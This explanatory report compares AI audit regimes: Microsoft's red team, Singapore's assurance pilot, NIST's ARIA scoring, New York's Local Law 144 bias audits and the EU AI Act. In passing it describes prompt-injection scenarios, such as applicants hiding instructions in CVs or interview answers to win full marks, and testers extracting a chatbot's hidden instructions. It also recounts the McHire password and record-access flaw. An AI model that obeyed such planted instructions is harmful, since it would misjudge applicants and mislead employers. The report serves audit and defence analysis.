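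None of the seven additions concerns unequal treatment. This doesn't prove that the team stopped testing for it, because the additions extend an older list. Agents may have created more new security problems than new fairness problems, or testers with a security background may have found mostly what they knew how to look for. Microsoft doesn't say how many of the year's operations tested for unfairness, so readers can't choose between these explanations.

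### What critics say about AI red teaming

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) accept that red teaming is useful but argue that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". Their survey of industry cases and research left them with questions about what red teaming means and what role it can play in regulation.

Microsoft's team agrees with much of this. Microsoft calls red teaming a first step, to be followed by work to measure and manage the risks, and Bullwinkel and colleagues say that securing AI systems will never be complete. But the team's published figures mostly measure how much work it does. The 2026 transparency report lists more than 100 operations in 2025, 1.5 times the previous year's total, but doesn't give the number of products that failed or flaws that remained after repairs. Microsoft also reviewed nearly 2,500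 generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026. Even if each red-team operation covered several of them, most of them probably reached users without a red-team operation.

Another criticism, from Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta's *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), is that testers concentrate on flaws in models and neglect the systems and people around them. The video case is a good answer to part of this, since the flaw was outside the model, and Bullwinkel and colleagues advise red teams to attack whole systems. However, Majumdar and colleagues also want red teams to start before anyone builds a product and to ask whether it needs AI at all, whereas the operations Bullwinkel and colleagues describe start once there is something to test.

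Microsoft doesn't really dispute Khlaaf's objection that prompting a model for harmful answers isn't red teaming in the cybersecurity sense. In slides from a 2024 talk, Pete Bryan, a lead on the team, openly distinguished AI red teaming from the traditional kind. Traditional red teams imitate real adversaries and usually work "double blind", which generally means that the defenders don't know about the test and the attackers have no inside information. AI red teams are generally only "single blind" and imitate ordinary users as well as attackers. The team has knowingly widened the term, but a customer who reads "red-teamed" in a product description may still assume the older meaning.

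The criticism most relevant to fairness is about who does the testing. It comes from Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), who work for Microsoft's research division, not its red team, and did not use internal information. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, they point out that red teams have had to draw up their own lists of harms, and that employees who do the testing may have little training in languages, culture, law or ethics. Similarly, social media companies that began by asking their own staff to judge content often underestimated the harms faced by women and minority groups.

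If Gillespie and colleagues are right, a security team that takes on fairness will test first for the kinds of unfairness its members already recognise. The stereotype of the secretary and the boss is very familiar, but an engineer in Seattle would be less likely to think of a prompt that reveals prejudice about caste or a regional accent.

Bullwinkel and colleagues share some of this concern. One of their lessons covers the human element of red teaming, and Microsoft says that testers have to translate their prompts and also redefine harms for different political and cultural settings. In July 2026 the company announced an External Red Team Alliance, starting with 18 universities on six continents. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) presents the alliance as a way to bring in universities, researchers and regional experts. These partners could suggest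 tests that Microsoft's staff would not think of. But if Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI keeps its role in defining the categories of harm, outside testers may find problems that fit none of them.

Microsoft's account doesn't show whether a merged team finds more than separate teams would, because Bullwinkel and colleagues had no separate teams to compare with. Other companies' names for their teams are little help. Gillespie and colleagues note that Google calls its AI red team "ethical hackers", which suggests a security team but doesn't show who at Google tests for fairness or whether the two groups exchange results.

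## Government pilots in Singapore and the United States

Government bodies in Singapore and the United States have run programmes that tested applications from many organisations against several kinds of risk, whereas Microsoft's red team tests one company's products. The organisations that deployed the applications chose the risks in Singapore, while a standards agency chose them in the United States. Neither programme gave the applications a pass or a certificate.

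### Singapore's rules

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singaporean government agency, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025 with its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation. The pilot brought together 16 specialist testing firms and 17 organisations that deploy generative AI. The applications included a hospital's tool for summarising medical reports, an airport chatbot and an assistant that drafts emails to a bank's wealthy clients. Twelve applications served an organisation's staff, and five served customers or the public.

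Every application had to use a large language model or a model that also handles images or sound, and be live or intended to go live. The testing firm could not have built or deployed the application. The firm had to run technical tests on the whole application, rather than review paperwork or test only the underlying model.

Each deployer listed the risks that mattered most to it, and the testers examined some of them. In most cases one firm did all the testing for an application, using a different test for each risk, and a single case study describes the testing of that application. IMDA and the foundation did not ask to see the results, so their report shows what deployers thought worth testing but not how many applications failed.

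| Risk | Applications tested | Nearest kind of testing |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate, incomplete or inconsistent output | 15 | Safety |
| Breach of laws or internal rules for the particular use | 9 | Depends on the rule |
| Unsafe content | 9 | Safety |
| Damage to reputation | 5 | None |
| Unfair bias | 5 | Fairness |
| Security | 3 | Security |
| Inappropriate disclosure of data | 3 | Security |
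| Too little transparency for users | 1 | None |

Only five of the 17 applications were tested for unfair bias, which tied for fourth place among the eight risks in the full list. The counts in the table are consistent with both of the foundation's published lists. The main report names only the three most common risks, accuracy, compliance and content safety, as those that interested most deployers. A brochure, *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, adds the two risks tied for fourth and so puts unfair bias among the "top five", which makes bias testing sound more common than it was.

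The main report identifies no application that underwent safety, security and fairness tests. Its totals don't show which risks were tested in the same application, but only three applications were counted under security, so at most three can have had both a security test and a bias test. If data disclosure also counts as security, the limit rises to five.

### A hiring tool tested for bias

One of the foundation's case studies, *Fairly AI x Mind* (2025), describes a real tool much like the fictional hiring model. MIND Interview, a Taiwanese start-up, offers software in which a language model scores applicants' answers to an employer's three most important interview questions. Hiring managers see the scores, but applicants do not. The testing firm Fairly AI ran four tests:

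- Bias: the testers invented applicants of different sexes and races, gave them identical answers and compared their scores. They wanted an impact ratio of at least 0.80 for sex, race and combinations of the two.
- Privacy: they reviewed the three questions by hand, then scanned the model's summaries and explanations for information about applicants' ages.
- Stress testing: they wrote good and bad answers, and expected the good ones to score above the average of all responses and the bad ones below it.
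- Benchmarking: they had another model, GPT-4o-mini, score the same answers and measured how far the two sets of scores differed.

The privacy test was meant to meet employment laws on age in the United States, Britain and Canada, so it was closer to a discrimination check than to a search for leaks. The stress test and the benchmark were closest to safety testing, because a tool that misjudges good answers harms applicants even when no one attacks it.

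Because the answers are identical, any consistent difference in scores between profiles must come from the sex or race in the profile. But the test can't detect whether a model marks down the phrasing of non-native speakers, for instance, because every invented applicant uses the same words. The case study gives the thresholds but no scores, so readers can't tell whether the tool met them.

Security was out of scope, on the grounds that the tool is internal and has no outside exposure. But applicants supply the text that the model reads. Even without being able to log in to the tool, an applicant could end an answer with an instruction to award full marks, much as the fictional applicant hid instructions in a CV.

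The case study lists security as untested, so it doesn't mislead a careful reader. The weakness is the decision about what to test. A security tester would have asked who controls the model's input, and would probably have put the attack back on the list of tests.

### A knowledge bot tested for leaks

A high-tech manufacturer made the opposite choice for an internal tool, a multilingual chatbot that gives access to product specifications and helps with troubleshooting. According to *Vulcan x High Tech Manufacturing Firm* (2025), the tests included automated red teaming for security and data leakage. Vulcan, the testing firm, tried to make the chatbot reveal confidential intellectual property or its own hidden instructions. The AI Verify Foundation explains that testers also used red teaming on internal applications where a malicious insider could do significant harm.

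Testing of CheckMate, a WhatsApp service that checks suspicious messages for the public, combined safety and security. *CheckMate x Advai* (2025) lists inaccuracy in ordinary use and adversarial attacks among its priorities. The two are connected because a scammer who tricks the service into calling a fraudulent message genuine endangers everyone who trusts the answer. Advai's testers used their knowledge of how the service's AI agent passes work from one step to the next to refine their attacks.

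Seven applications in the pilot underwent red teaming, more than the three counted under security, partly because red teams also look for unsafe content. At Changi Airport, for example, the firm PRISM Eval used adversarial prompts to test a chatbot in six areas of content safety.

"Content safety" can also be mistaken for fairness. In *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025), testers checked whether a customer-service chatbot for Malaysian public bodies and utilities could produce religiously, culturally or racially offensive content. Such a test doesn't show whether the chatbot serves Tamil speakers worse than Malay speakers.

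### How much a few hundred test cases can show

Many of the engagements took 50 to 100 hours of work, spread over two to four weeks. The participants spent much of that time deciding what to test and how, and most testers used only a few hundred test cases. In 13 of the 17 engagements, the participants had trouble finding or generating suitable test data. Human reviewers and language models acting as judges each evaluated results in 13 or 14 of the engagements.

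By the formulas for the hiring model, 300 runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 1%. If the testers divided 300 cases evenly between two groups, they would probably detect a 16-percentage-point gap in selection rates but miss a 10-point gap. Fairly AI's use of identical answers reduces the problem, because differences between applicants' answers no longer add noise. But the model's scores still varied from run to run, and the firm struggled to decide how many repetitions it needed.

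Even specialists can underestimate the numbers. In a guest essay in the main report, Safeer Mohiuddin, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI, puts the number of prompts needed to catch a 0.01% failure with 99.99% confidence at about 10,000. With 10,000 independent prompts, the chance of seeing at least one such failure is only 63%:

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

A tester would need about 92,000 prompts for 99.99% confidence. Only two of the pilot's testing firms, PRISM Eval and Verify AI, used tens or hundreds of thousands of test cases.

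### Bias in the Starter Kit and the Sandbox

Participants in the pilot wanted common standards for what to test and how. IMDA responded with a Starter Kit of voluntary guidelines. The AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* lists four risks covered by the version released for consultation in May 2025: hallucination (invented content), undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial attack. That version did not treat bias as a separate risk, although testers had just examined five applications for it.

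IMDA's later *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* has a separate part on bias, called "Bias in Decision Making", alongside parts on hallucination, undesirable content, data leakage and adversarial prompts. The bias part covers parity testing, which generally means comparing outcomes between groups, and perturbation testing, which generally means changing one detail, such as a name, to see whether the output changes. Fairly AI's bias test combined the two ideas. The title "Bias in Decision Making" suits hiring tools and credit models better than a chatbot that makes no decisions but gives some users worse answers.

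In July 2025, IMDA and the foundation turned the pilot into a continuing programme. *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), an entry in an OECD policy database, describes engagements of up to three months that end in a published case study or report. The entry lists seven kinds of risk from the Starter Kit: the four from the consultation version, plus effects on safety and health, lack of human oversight, and breaches of regulations or compliance requirements.

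Bias is not among the seven, possibly because the list follows an earlier version of the kit. A deployer could still test for bias because the law requires it. But if no discrimination law obviously covers the application, a deployer working from the list would see nothing to suggest a fairness test.

One Sandbox engagement comes close to covering all three kinds of testing. Vulcan tested *Jingjai*, an assistant that gives insurance information to employees, for undesirable content, data leakage and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. The listed risks also include multilingual and multicultural ones, with tests in languages including English and Thai. These language tests, like the nine-language tests of AI agents, are evidence about fairness only if someone compares the results between languages.

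### The layers of NIST's pilot

The US standards agency NIST ran a smaller pilot for a research programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Five organisations submitted seven applications (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*). The programme's lead at the time told AFCEA, an association for defence and government technology professionals, that NIST had not designed ARIA for oversight or certification.

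NIST used harmless substitutes for dangerous situations. NIST (2025) describes three:

- TV Spoilers: the application must discuss a series without giving away the plot. Spoilers stand in for private, proprietary or dangerous information.
- Meal Planner: the application must respect a user's dietary needs. Breaking them stands in for risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias.
- Pathfinder: the application must give accurate travel advice. Invented landmarks or routes stand in for confident falsehoods in general.

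The scenarios therefore correspond loosely to security, fairness and safety. In each one, NIST counted both releasing prohibited content and withholding permitted content as breaking the rules, so an application could not get a good result by refusing every request.

The first layer of the evaluation, testing, has three levels. In model testing, a script sends fixed prompts, such as a request for hamburger recipes followed by a mention of a nut allergy. In red teaming, people try to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people use it normally, for instance to plan a meal.

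In the second layer, assessment, trained annotators read the conversations and answer set questions, such as whether the application broke a rule or gave outdated information. NIST did not tell the annotators which level a conversation came from, although attacks were often easy to recognise. Red teamers and field testers also filled in questionnaires about their experience. The third layer, measurement, turns all these answers into scores.

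### From questionnaires to one score

NIST's scoring method uses a structure that *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) calls a measurement tree. The bottom level contains individual answers, converted to a scale from 0 to 10 on which higher numbers mean more risk. Each higher level summarises the one below, and a reader can trace any total back to the answers that produced it. The published examples use data from 51 red teamers, 19 field testers and annotations of 196 sessions.

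The Meal Planner example shows how the score works. Annotators' answers about the scripted prompts gave five scores, which NIST averaged:

(9.00 + 7.00 + 5.33 + 4.24 + 5.95) / 5 ≈ 6.30

For red teaming, it averaged the annotators' score of 3.74 and the red teamers' own score of 3.05 to get 3.39. For field testing, the corresponding scores of 3.56 and 2.03 gave 2.80. The overall score is the worst of the three levels:

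max(6.30, 3.39, 2.80) = 6.30

Taking the maximum stops good results from hiding a bad one, much like requiring the hiring model to pass in every area. But it can make the result depend on the least reliable measurement. Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the high scores behind the 6.30 came from small samples. People who used the meal planner in the ordinary way had a much better impression of it.

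Below the top level, the method can still hide a serious failure. In the TV Spoilers example, field testers' answers to five questions scored 5.00, 1.67, 5.00, 5.00 and 0.00. The last score, the best possible, was for the question most relevant to leaks, which was whether the application had revealed spoilers. NIST summarised the five scores by their median (the middle value), which was 5.00. The median would have been the same if the spoiler score had been 10 instead of 0.

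The overall score for that application, 4.29, came from field testing, and much of it reflected users who found the answers unhelpful or incomplete. Annotators gave the application a worse score, 5.40, for breaking its rules during red teaming, but NIST averaged that figure with eight others, including one for unnatural dialogue. Readers can still find the 5.40 in the published tree, which makes the tree more useful than a single number. However, the 5.40 doesn't separate leaks from unnecessary refusals, because NIST counted both as rule-breaking.

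### What NIST found

The travel planner had the lowest published risk score, 2.88. The three scores can't be used to rank the applications, because each application did a different task and NIST had not yet worked out the margins of error.

Across the whole pilot, seven annotators assessed 508 conversations. Of their initial judgements, 185 found that an application had broken its rules, 445 found that it had not, and 111 were undecided. In the calibrated results, 49 judgements (18%) found a violation and 218 did not. These totals mix scripted prompts, attacks and ordinary use, so 18% is not a failure rate for normal users.

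Greenberg and colleagues also found recurring problems with unnatural dialogue and superfluous information. The evidence for superfluous information is weak. The three applications each scored 4.69 for it in red teaming, and 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 in field testing. Such similar scores are surprising for three different applications on three different tasks, and readers can learn little about any one application from them.

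### Fairness and security without scores

NIST's ARIA pilot gave a risk score only for validity and reliability, which roughly means whether the application does its intended job and keeps doing it. It did not score fairness or security. *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) had described plans for four measures in the pilot, including separate ones for safety and for fairness with "harmful bias managed". NIST intended to expand the set to ten.

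The red teaming provides some evidence about security, because an application that reveals a plot twist under pressure might also reveal a secret. The evidence is indirect, because a developer may protect private records with access controls that have no equivalent for television plots, and NIST's red teamers attacked only through conversation.

There is less evidence on fairness. Recommending nuts to someone with a nut allergy is a safety failure because it endangers that person. It would also be a fairness failure if the meal planner respected some groups' dietary needs more reliably than others, such as vegetarians over Muslims. NIST published no comparison between groups. With only 19 field testers and one result from each, the auditors could expect to detect a gap between two groups only if it were at least roughly 55 percentage points.

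NIST did not score all four risks, but it planned to keep the scores separate. Schwartz and colleagues proposed showing them side by side, like the profile of the hiring model. Greenberg and colleagues' mathematics also supports separate scores. Under their definition, one tree ranks as no riskier than another only if its score is no higher at every point. Suppose one system scores 2 for safety and 6 for fairness, and another scores 4 and 3. Neither ranks above the other, so a buyer has to decide which risk matters more.

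In September 2026 NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, a guide to the components of an ARIA-style evaluation. An organisation planning its own evaluation will also have to choose which risks to score.

### When the deployer chooses the scope

In the Singapore pilot, accuracy was tested most often, in 15 of the 17 applications. This is as would be expected, since most of the applications summarised or looked up information and deployers notice wrong answers in daily use. Accuracy tests cover part of safety testing. Harmful content came second, and the AI Verify Foundation considers it particularly important for applications that face the public.

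Fairness testing depended more on outside pressure. MIND Interview had a strong legal reason to test for bias because recruitment laws in many places address it. The legal risk is less obvious when an internal chatbot gives some employees worse help, and those employees may never complain because they see only their own answers.

Security testing depended on whether the deployer could picture an attacker. The manufacturer considered a disloyal employee and CheckMate considered scammers, but MIND Interview did not consider an applicant with a reason to cheat. The five deployers with customer-facing applications had the most obvious attackers, yet the foundation counts only three of the pilot's applications under security.

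Many of these omissions may have been sensible. A tool that restructures computer code is unlikely to discriminate, so testing it for fairness could take time from more useful tests. Time limits also narrowed the scope. The firm that tested a bank's internal chatbot normally assesses six kinds of risk, including ethical and security risks, but *Internal GenAI chatbot* (2025) describes a pilot that concentrated on accuracy, robustness and completeness. No certificate depended on the results, so deployers had little reason to avoid testing areas where they expected to fail. They would have more reason to do so if customers or regulators began to treat participation as a sign of approval.

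Taking the choice of what to test away from deployers does not guarantee wider coverage. NIST chose ARIA's scenarios itself and planned to measure safety and fairness, but published a score for only one kind of risk. Having a specialist in each field review the reasons for leaving that field out would be a more direct remedy.

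## New York City's audit for bias alone

Since July 2023, employers in New York City have needed an independent audit of certain hiring tools before using them. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires this audit to test only for bias. Fairness testing was optional in Singapore's pilot, and most deployers left it out. New York's law makes it compulsory but gives employers considerable discretion in deciding whether their tools need it.

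### Which hiring tools the law covers

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to produce a simple result about a candidate, such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation. The employer must also use that result to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rule, this happens in only three cases:

- The employer relies on the result alone.
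- The employer gives the result more weight than any other criterion.
- The employer uses the result to overrule other evidence, including a person's opinion.

The law can therefore require an audit from one employer but not from another that bought the same software. It applies if a CV score counts for 40% of a decision and an interview and references count for 30% each, but no longer applies if the employer moves ten percentage points from the CV score to the interview.

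The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, explains in its guide *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that the law covers screening at any stage, but not searching for people who have not yet applied. The employer, not the vendor, must make sure the audit takes place.

### What the auditor has to calculate

For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates the selection rate and impact ratio of each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. The employer publishes these figures, along with the number of applicants whose sex or race is unknown, and needs a new audit every year. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer may keep using a tool with a bad ratio, although other laws against discrimination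 still apply.

The median can hide a large gap at the cut-off an employer uses. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the women's impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, the ratio falls to 4/16, or 0.25. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) call the median unrealistic for this reason and want auditors to measure gaps across the whole range of scores.

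Small groups cause a different problem. The city's rule illustrates the calculation with 2,571 applicants in 14 combined groups. Only Native American women have an impact ratio below 0.80. The tool selected seven of the 17, which gives a ratio of 0.79, and one more selection would have raised it to 0.90. But the auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. These women make up only 0.7%, so an auditor could lawfully leave the example's one warning figure out of the published table.

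### What the auditor can ignore

The auditor doesn't have to check whether the tool can predict who will do the job well. A tool that effectively chose at random would, with enough applicants, get impact ratios close to 1. The auditor also doesn't have to check whether applicants can cheat with hidden text or whether outsiders can read applicants' files. The law requires employers to tell applicants, on request, what type of data the tool collects, its source and the retention policy, but not to show that the data are secure. The required calculations also leave out age and disability.

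These are minimum requirements, and some auditors do more. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2026), on an automated interviewer made by Eightfold AI, has sections on governance and risk assessment as well as disparate impact.

### How many employers posted an audit

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students look for audits as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers, mostly ones that hire Cornell University graduates, for up to 30 minutes each. After Wright and colleagues checked the results, they had audits from 18 employers. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 (5%) had posted audits.

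The other 95% were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may have used no such tool, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Outsiders can't check this, because they don't know how much weight an employer gives to a score. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an audit is missing and the public can't tell whether anyone has broken the law.

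Employers also have a reason to leave a bad audit unpublished. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts separately, so Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published ratio below 0.80 could help the plaintiff. Several auditors told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

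Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.80. This could be because employers withheld bad results, or because most of the audited tools treated groups fairly evenly.

### What the posted audits show

Gerchick and colleagues gathered every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Of the 116 audits, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.80.

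That figure conflicts less than it seems to with the earlier nine in 386, because a full audit contains 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations. If each ratio independently had a 9/386 chance of being below 0.80, about 42% of audits would contain at least one.

Employers do publish some unfavourable numbers. But auditors apply the shared formula to very different data, so the numbers are less comparable than they look. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and such gaps can change the ratio substantially. In the city's own example, a tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.84, and also assessed 250 people whose sex or race was unknown. If all 250 were Black, the ratio would be 0.51 if the tool rejected them all and 1.27 if it selected them all.

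Such extremes are unlikely, but Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the published ratios they could check might be below 0.80 in the worst case. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

The city also allows auditors to use invented "test data" when there are too few real applicants, and 16% of the reports did so. In one case the auditors generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so their ratios reflected that function rather than the hiring tool. Employers can share an audit based on pooled data, even if they use different cut-offs or hire for different jobs. A reader often can't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.

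Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Even the definition of the impact ratio caused trouble. The most selected group is always the comparison, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of audits had at least one that did.

### The Comptroller's review of enforcement

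The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement of the law in December 2025 and judged it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The criticisms included poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. RiskTemplate's employer guide, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), reports that the Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, while the city's department had found one.

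The department relied largely on complaints, but applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know exists. In 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. They write for DCI, a consultancy that sells these bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. Cunningham and Witt (August 2026) still cited the Comptroller's findings as a sign of where regulation was heading.

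*Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, told companies to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department, which has a new commissioner, more money and more staff. The alert covers the department's work in general, so it gives reason to expect hiring cases but isn't evidence that there have been any.

### The McDonald's hiring chatbot

Most McDonald's franchisees recruit through McHire, a website where applicants talk to Olivia, a chatbot made by Paradox.ai. Olivia collects contact details and preferred shifts, and gives applicants a personality test. In June 2025 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry spent a few hours looking for weaknesses in the site. They describe two in *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, on Carroll's website.

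First, a login page for Paradox staff accepted "123456" as both username and password, which gave the researchers administrator access to a test restaurant. They then applied for a job there and saw that the site fetched each applicant's record by number. Theirs was about 64,185,742. When they asked for a lower number, the server sent them a stranger's details without checking whether they had permission. They could have retrieved names, addresses, phone numbers and chats from more than 64 million applications.

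Paradox wrote in a blog post, quoted by the cybersecurity news site Krebs on Security (2025), that it was confident nobody else had used the account, and that the researchers had viewed only five chats containing candidates' information. The password stopped working within two hours of the researchers' report.

Ten weeks earlier, on 21 April 2025, Holistic AI had completed a bias audit for Paradox in connection with Local Law 144, according to McHire's *A purposeful, thoughtful approach to ethical AI*. Impact ratios could not have revealed the password, because they depend only on who applied and how the tool selected or scored applicants.

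Whether the law applied to McHire depends on how each restaurant in the city used the test results, not on the existence of that audit. Carroll and Curry's first application stopped after the personality test, apparently to wait for a human reviewer. McHire advises employers to consider test results along with other information and not to treat them as a fixed reason to reject someone. A manager who followed this advice might not need an audit, but one who interviewed only the top scorers probably would. A chatbot that only collected applicants' phone numbers and preferred shifts would not fall under the law.

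Other audits are no better guide to whether the law covers a tool. Holistic AI's *Summary of Results for Sense’s Chatbot* (2024) lists a different hiring chatbot as a covered tool. In *Gem Independent Bias Audit*, the auditor tested a model "as though" the law covered it and declined to decide whether it did.

It is also uncertain whether a broader audit would have found the weakness. Carroll and Curry tried to manipulate Olivia with planted instructions and failed, so a security test limited to the chatbot might have produced a good result. Paradox had passed audits against two security standards, ISO 27001 and SOC 2, in 2019. Its annual penetration tests, in which hired testers try to break in, had missed the account. Paradox told Krebs on Security that in 2019 its contractors did not have to meet its internal security standards. A merged audit would have helped only if the testers had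 examined the staff login and the server that held the records.

### Narrow scope, employer discretion and weak enforcement

Defenders of a bias-only audit can point to the 116 published audits. NIST planned a fairness score for its pilot but published none, and Singapore's deployers tested five of 17 applications for bias without having to reveal the results. In New York, an auditor can't offset a bad impact ratio with a good security result, or skip the fairness test to save time. But a merged audit could offer the same protection if the law required a separate, public fairness section, because much of the benefit comes from making the figures compulsory and public.

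Only 5% of employers had posted audits, but the others could avoid posting one because of how the law defines a covered tool, not because it focuses on bias. A law that required safety, security and fairness tests under the same definition would let employers avoid audits in the same way. Its audits would probably cost more, so employers would have more reason to avoid them.

| Problem | Main cause | Would safety and security tests help? | Would stronger enforcement help? |
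|---|---|---|---|
| An employer decides that its tool is not covered | Definition of a covered tool | No | Only if the employer is wrong |
| An employer with a covered tool posts no audit | Little risk of a fine | No | Yes |
| Ratios rest on missing, pooled or invented data | Rules on data | No | Partly, since the rules allow much of this |
| A staff password exposes applicants' records | Audit limited to bias | Yes, if testers look beyond the AI model | No |

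Nobody knows how many employers use covered tools, so nobody can say how many audits are missing because of the definition and how many because of weak enforcement. The Comptroller's 17 instances suggest that enforcement matters a good deal, though they were only possible violations. The definition seems to matter too, since 23 employers considered themselves exempt, but some of them may have used no AI in hiring.

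The law may also have changed employers' behaviour in ways that don't show up in a count of audits. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated tools elsewhere but had held back from using them for jobs in New York. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, because the law doesn't require employers to publish impact ratios for decisions made by people.

Wright and colleagues propose limiting employers' discretion by covering any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, no matter how much weight the employer gives it. Gerchick and colleagues propose requiring employers to register an audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool, so that the agency could look for missing audits without waiting for a complaint. Lawmakers could make both changes and keep the audit limited to bias, but they would need a separate security requirement to protect applicants'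 records.

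## The EU AI Act's single conformity assessment

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, covers bias, safety and security in one procedure, while New York requires a test for bias and leaves safety and security to other laws. Under the Act, a company that sells a hiring tool will have to compile one technical file on the tool's risks, data, accuracy and security. If the company concludes that the tool meets every requirement, it signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, which allows it to sell the tool across the EU.

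Conformity assessment applies to "high-risk" AI systems. A system can qualify as high-risk if its use appears in Annex III, a list that includes biometrics, education and employment. It can also qualify if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside check under EU product law, as many medical devices do. Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties and a voluntary code of practice.

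The Act places most duties on the provider, meaning the company that develops a system (or has it developed) and sells it under its own name. The organisation that uses the system is the deployer. Under the Act, the vendor of a hiring tool therefore has to have it assessed, whereas in New York the employer has to arrange the audit.

The Act merges the report and the verdict, two of the five things an audit can merge. A provider can still use separate teams and tests for safety, security and fairness. Nobody has had to complete an assessment yet, because the requirements apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

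### What a provider has to show

Article 9 requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and reduce them as far as is technically feasible. The remaining risk must be acceptable for each hazard as well as overall (European Commission, *Article 9*), so a provider can't use a good fairness result to make up for an unacceptable security flaw, as it could with an averaged score.

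The provider decides what is acceptable. Article 9 requires it to test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance, but contains no figures for either.

The European Commission's *Article 10* requires the provider to examine the data used to train, validate and test a system for biases that are likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The provider must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce these biases. The missing images of dark skin in Khlaaf's skin-cancer example would count as such a bias, because they endanger both patients' health and their equal treatment.

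Article 10 doesn't specify a fairness measure, which groups to compare or a minimum number of cases. It also covers data rather than decisions. A hiring tool trained on equal numbers of men and women may still shortlist men more often, and the provider can discover this only by comparing the tool's decisions for the two groups. The duty to make that comparison comes mainly from Article 9, because unequal shortlisting is a foreseeable risk to a fundamental right.

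*Article 15* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The system must withstand both faults and outsiders who try to change its outputs. The article covers attacks such as tampering with training data and feeding the system inputs designed to cause mistakes, so it would cover instructions hidden in a CV.

Article 15 also covers one fairness problem. If a system keeps learning after sale, the provider has to limit the risk that biased outputs will shape its later inputs. For example, a hiring tool that learns from the careers of people it selected may never receive data about the people it wrongly rejected.

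The provider must declare in the instructions for use the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Under Article 13, the instructions must also give the system's performance for specific groups when appropriate. Neither requirement sets a minimum, so if a provider accurately declares that its tool is right 70% of the time, someone still has to decide whether that is good enough.

| Article | What the provider has to show | What the Act leaves open |
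|---|---|---|
| 9 | The remaining risks to health, safety and fundamental rights are acceptable | Metrics, thresholds and how much risk is acceptable |
| 10 | The data are suitable, and the provider has looked for harmful biases and dealt with them | Groups to compare, number of cases and definition of fairness |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity are at an appropriate level | How accurate and how resistant to attack the system must be |
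| 43 | The system has gone through the right assessment procedure | Which tests the assessor should run |

### Sensitive data and outside testers

EU data protection law restricts some of the data needed to compare groups. It gives special protection to information about ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, among other things, but not to sex or age. The vendor of a hiring tool can therefore compare men with women under the ordinary data rules, but needs a special legal basis to use applicants' real ethnicity.

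The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, added Article 4a to replace and extend an earlier rule. The article allows providers of high-risk systems to use specially protected data when this is "strictly necessary" for detecting and correcting bias. Several of its conditions affect how a merged audit can be organised.

The provider must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, is not enough. If a test with invented applicants, like Fairly AI's in Singapore, is enough, the provider may not use data on real people's ethnicity. It has a better case for using real data if it suspects a bias that such a test would miss, such as one against non-native speakers' phrasing.

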